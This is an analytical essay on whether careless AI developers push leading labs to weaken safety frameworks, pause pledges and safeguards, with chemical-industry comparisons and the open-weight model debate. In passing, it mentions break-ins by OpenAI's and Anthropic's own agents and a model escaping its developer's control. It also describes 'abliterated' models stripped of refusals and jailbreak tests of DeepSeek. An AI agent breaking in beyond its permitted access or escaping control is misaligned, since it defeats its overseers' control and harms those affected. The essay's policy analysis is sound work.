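The private companies in these studies still faced government oversight. American law requires large industrial plants to report their emissions even if the public has never heard of the owner, and inspectors can visit. An AI start-up with no famous products may be both unknown to journalists and exempt from the main reporting duties. The good record of private manufacturers is therefore only weak evidence that such a start-up will be careful.

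## Can a careless trailing developer lower the leaders' standards?

A start-up with few users may do little direct harm by skipping safety tests, but it can still affect how careful larger developers are. They may cite its conduct to justify relaxing their own safeguards, or cut safety spending to win back customers who left for its cheaper product. A scandal at the start-up could have the opposite effect if the leaders began policing it to protect the industry's reputation.

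### Clauses about competitors

Some frontier safety frameworks contain a competitor-relative clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals release comparable systems without them. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (a non-profit research group in London), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen published frameworks, at least six of which refer, openly or by implication, to rivals' models.

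| Developer | What could justify weaker safeguards, October 2025 | Conditions attached |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI | A rival releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Confirm the facts, announce the change, don't meaningfully raise overall risk, stay more protective than the rival |
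| Google DeepMind | Its model is no more capable than public models with weaker security | None stated |
| Meta | The threatened harm could happen without this particular model | None stated |
| Microsoft | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already give similar help | None stated |
| Amazon | Public research or existing tools already give similar help | None stated |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind respond to a rival's weak precautions. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider how much danger a model adds to what is already available, so a rival's release can affect their assessments even if the rival developed it carefully. If a Chinese open-weight model could already help someone carry out a certain attack, a Meta model that gave the same help might fall below Meta's "critical" threshold.

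None of these provisions mentions a rival's size or fame. But a developer can invoke one only if it knows what the rival's model can do, and OpenAI promised to "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed before adjusting anything. Open-weight models are the easiest to check, so a closed model from an obscure start-up would be much harder to use as a justification. The most likely trigger is therefore a capable, open and fairly well-known developer such as DeepSeek.

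Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to OpenAI's clause as soon as it appeared. The clause was still in place in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute criticised it. The following month, OpenAI started rewriting the whole framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### When matching a rival raises the total risk

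The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard on one model achieves little if criminals can use another model that lacks it. Williams and colleagues find this argument intuitive but hard to verify. A developer would have to show that the rival's model had crossed a danger threshold, that its safeguards were weaker, and that relaxing the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

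Developers struggle to judge whether even their own models need stricter safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stricter safeguards without having determined whether the model needed them. A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess, because companies keep some of them secret and others don't show in a model's answers. A developer that wants to save money also has a reason to underestimate its rival's safeguards.

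Whether total risk rises when a leading developer lowers its standards depends on the type of danger. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues say the risk would stay the same only if criminals already knew about the less protected model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both. Criminals may not know which model is least protected, and may try the famous one. In that case, a careless developer does less harm because it is obscure, and a famous developer that copied its standards would do more.

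For accidents, such as a chatbot encouraging someone to attempt suicide, the number of users matters most. As an invented example, suppose a small rival has 10 million users and harms one in 100,000 of them, while a leader has a billion users and harms one in a million. The rival harms 100 people and the leader harms 1,000, for a total of 1,100. If the leader adopts the rival's standard, it harms 10,000 people and the total rises to 10,100. OpenAI's clause would forbid this change because it would clearly increase the overall risk. Anthropic's clause was based on the assumption that the company's own contribution would be small, which is a strange assumption for a leading developer.

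Risks from models that act on their own could add up too. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping its developer's control, a second like it would roughly double the chance that some model escapes, and each risk might increase the other.

Other industries seldom treat a competitor's poor safety as a reason to lower standards. European transport regulators compare a new system with the best existing ones, and Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor had killed more people. The EU's code of practice seems to allow AI developers to compare their security with that of open models, but is unclear about other safeguards. A developer that uses such a clause could also face lawsuits for removing a protection against a danger it had already recognised.

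Even accurate judgments could lower standards over time. If several developers each accept a small increase in risk, the increases accumulate. If they all measure themselves against the least careful company, that company sets the standard for everyone. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival is only a partial defence. If the rival's filter blocked 10% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could keep its promise with one that blocked 15%.

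### The weakened pledges to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023, committed the company to pausing development and release if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. The version of 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Anthropic weakened its promises about future models but, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, did not lower any safeguard already in place. The promise of security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model's parameters, for example, became a recommendation for the whole industry.

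Anthropic's old pledge had an escape clause, which in 2023 covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the clause to any rival that passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 policy replaced strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax if rivals were lax with less demanding ones that it promises to strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

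Anthropic weakened its promise because of what rivals might do. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem: if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it made little sense to make one-sided commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reports. But the policy also acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

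Anthropic had another motive, unrelated to competitors' conduct. Williams and Freund explain that under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to admit it.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their pledges too. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all three still listed conditions for halting both development and release in December 2025, so the dispute is over how firm those conditions are. OpenAI weakened its pledge with the clause that makes it depend on what competitors do. Google's framework of February 2025 made adoption of its measures depend partly on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google deleted that condition from the next version but still said its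 security recommendations were of limited use unless the whole field applied them. One reviewer judged that Google had in effect cancelled its earlier commitments to pause.

Meta's 2025 framework said the company would stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk. In April 2026, Meta replaced it with one that *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls "more rigorous", but one reviewer thought Meta had backslid on pausing. Both could be right, since a framework can cover more dangers while promising less about stopping. The reviewer was one of a few people chosen by an organisation that, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk.

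### Which competitors do they mean?

Anthropic's policy names no competitor, and Google refers only to "all relevant organisations". Amodei estimates that Anthropic's closest rivals are American companies and that Chinese developers are further behind. A pause by Anthropic would therefore first benefit companies that the press watches just as closely. xAI, one of the least careful American developers, is also well known.

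The leaders may also have copied one another. Anthropic, which has the best safety grade, broadened its escape clause in October 2024. Google added its language about competitors four months later, and OpenAI added its clause two months after that. This order fits imitation among leaders better than pressure from little-known firms, though it doesn't prove it. Williams and Freund worry that the 2026 change will have a similar effect, because many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

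The leaders' conditions for a general slowdown do involve foreign rivals. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All three make this conditional on companies in several countries, including China, stopping at the same time under terms that outsiders can verify. A Chinese developer that few Americans had heard of could therefore prevent such a pause by refusing inspection.

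Weak scrutiny of one developer can also weaken Anthropic's remaining commitments, even if no one finds that the developer skipped a test. Anthropic says it will match its competitors' safety for models that could automate the work of top research teams. But this commitment applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make a strong case that their risks are contained. One capable developer that published nothing could keep the commitment from taking effect. Anthropic separately promises to delay as needed for safety if it is clearly ahead, which requires clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up. A secretive rival makes that harder to establish.

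A company can weaken its pledge and still be cautious. Both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026, and Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But dropping the promise reduces the reputational penalty for carrying on, which is *R* in the earlier rule. Williams and Freund note that releasing a model in breach of the old pledge would have attracted a lot of public scrutiny, and they expect a much milder reaction to a report that calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release. They still prefer an honest statement of what the company will do to a promise it would not keep, but say a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

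### Do buyers care about safety?

Careless developers could put pressure on the leaders more directly by taking their customers. Output from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra costs over 80 times as much as output from DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. Buyers who choose the cheaper models also give up less quality than they used to. A September 2026 Mozilla report put open-weight models just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. Mozilla promotes open software, so it has an interest in reporting a small gap.

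Surveys suggest that business buyers care about their own security. In *Open source technology in the age of AI* (2025), McKinsey, the Mozilla Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers. About 60% of decision-makers said open-source AI cost less to set up than comparable proprietary tools, and 62% of respondents had concerns about cybersecurity. More than three-quarters still expected to use more open-source AI.

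Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that open-source models handled 13% of businesses' AI workloads, down from 19% six months earlier. It attributed this mainly to their weaker performance, so the fall is not good evidence that buyers were avoiding unsafe models. If performance was the obstacle, the narrower performance gap in 2026 should have reduced it.

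Neither survey measured whether buyers would pay more for a model whose developer had tested it for dangerous uses, and there is little reason to expect that they would. A company that picks a chatbot for its customer service would suffer if the model leaked data or insulted customers, but it loses nothing if a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack. Buyers can also choose an open-weight model for safety reasons, because they can keep their data on their own machines, and Mistral told Axios that its customers can build in the controls they need. Researchers could test buyers' preferences better by offering them similar models with different prices and safety records and seeing which they chose.

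Losing customers would lower the leaders' standards only if cutting safety helped to win them back. Cutting safety would do little to make their prices competitive. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Even if computing accounted for Astra's whole price, switching off the monitoring could lower that price only from $50 to about $42 per million tokens, still roughly 70 times DeepSeek's. OpenAI added this monitoring while cheap rivals were improving. Competition is more likely to threaten safety work that takes time, because releasing a better model sooner gives customers a reason to pay the higher price.

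### What the chemical industry did after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, but the disaster damaged trust in chemical makers generally. In 1988 the industry's American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required members to follow common principles and codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention.

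Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company also lowered the share prices of other firms in the industry, especially those in similar lines of business. This spillover shrank after the industry began Responsible Care, its self-regulation programme. Well-run companies therefore had a financial reason to care about how other firms behaved.

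The programme was less successful at reducing its members' pollution. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members. Companies with well-known names were more likely to join, and so were those that polluted more than others in their sector. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that unless somebody can punish members, such programmes attract firms that want the good name without the work. Responsible Care then had no outside audits or explicit penalties.

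The industry had thus protected its reputation without showing that its members polluted less. In two later studies, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) found that membership increased plants' pollution but reduced their accidents. An explosion makes the news and hurts every chemical company, while slightly higher emissions seldom do. If AI developers policed one another to protect their reputation, they would probably work hardest to prevent public disasters and do less about shortened tests that outsiders couldn't see.

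AI companies may not share a reputation to the same extent. In Morning Consult's American survey, trust fell for most leading AI brands, which would fit a shared reputation, but it rose for Gemini. A scandal at DeepSeek might bring stricter laws for everyone, or it might send customers to OpenAI. Leaders have a reason to prevent a rival's scandal only if they expect to lose more from the laws than they gain from the customers.

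Leading AI developers also have less control over their competitors than chemical companies had. The chemical association could require its members to take part in its safety programme, Responsible Care, but DeepSeek doesn't want to join any association that could require it to run safety tests. The White House accord calls for outside auditors, which Responsible Care lacked in its early years, but only large American companies have signed it. A leader that wants foreign developers to be more careful has to ask governments to act.

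### The dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning American policymakers about powerful open-weight models, especially Chinese ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. On safety, Amodei argues that once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't withdraw access, improve the safeguards or stop someone from misusing the model.

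People do remove the safeguards. Sites such as Hugging Face let anyone download "abliterated" models, which have been altered so that they no longer refuse harmful requests. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that the alteration doesn't give a model new abilities. Supporters say such models help security researchers. Flick finds this plausible but thinks the possible harm outweighs the benefit.

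Critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, call the leaders' campaign regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves. Safety requirements could protect the largest firms by making it harder for competitors to release models. Max von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". He accepts that many of their fears are sincere, but points out that they have spent enormous sums and have little to protect them from cheaper rivals.

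Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, found it suspicious that American companies called for a slower pace just as Chinese models were undercutting their prices. She thinks the companies have both safety and commercial concerns. The timing also has an innocent explanation, since the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents happened in the same months. But those agents ran on closed models, so the incidents are a poor argument for singling out open ones.

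An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company was against openness, telling Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" and showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. OpenAI publishes its own open-weight models, but it had not explained how open models would fit into such a framework. It has also complained about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this to American models. The complaint is mainly about copying, but advocates of open models fear that measures against distillation could also restrict models that developers built independently.

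Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser to the Biden White House, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research, because scientists can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones. Mistral argues that open models also let outsiders check the power of the few companies that would otherwise decide in private what is safe. Restricting open-weight models might therefore reduce scrutiny of the developers that publish the least about their own tests.

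A company's commercial motive doesn't make its safety argument wrong. CAISI's jailbreak tests of DeepSeek's models, for example, are evidence for the leaders' concern. But it should count against a proposal if it burdens rivals and spares the company proposing it. Anthropic and OpenAI differ by this standard. Anthropic endorsed a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. Weeks later OpenAI endorsed a version with neither provision. Anthropic's preferred bill would have bound Anthropic too, although a small developer would find twice-yearly independent tests much harder to afford.

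Von Thun prefers public rules and cites the EU's AI Act, whose duties for models that pose systemic risks apply to both open and closed models. Some trailing developers may also become more careful without being shut out. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has set up a team to study the risks of increasingly capable AI, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware.
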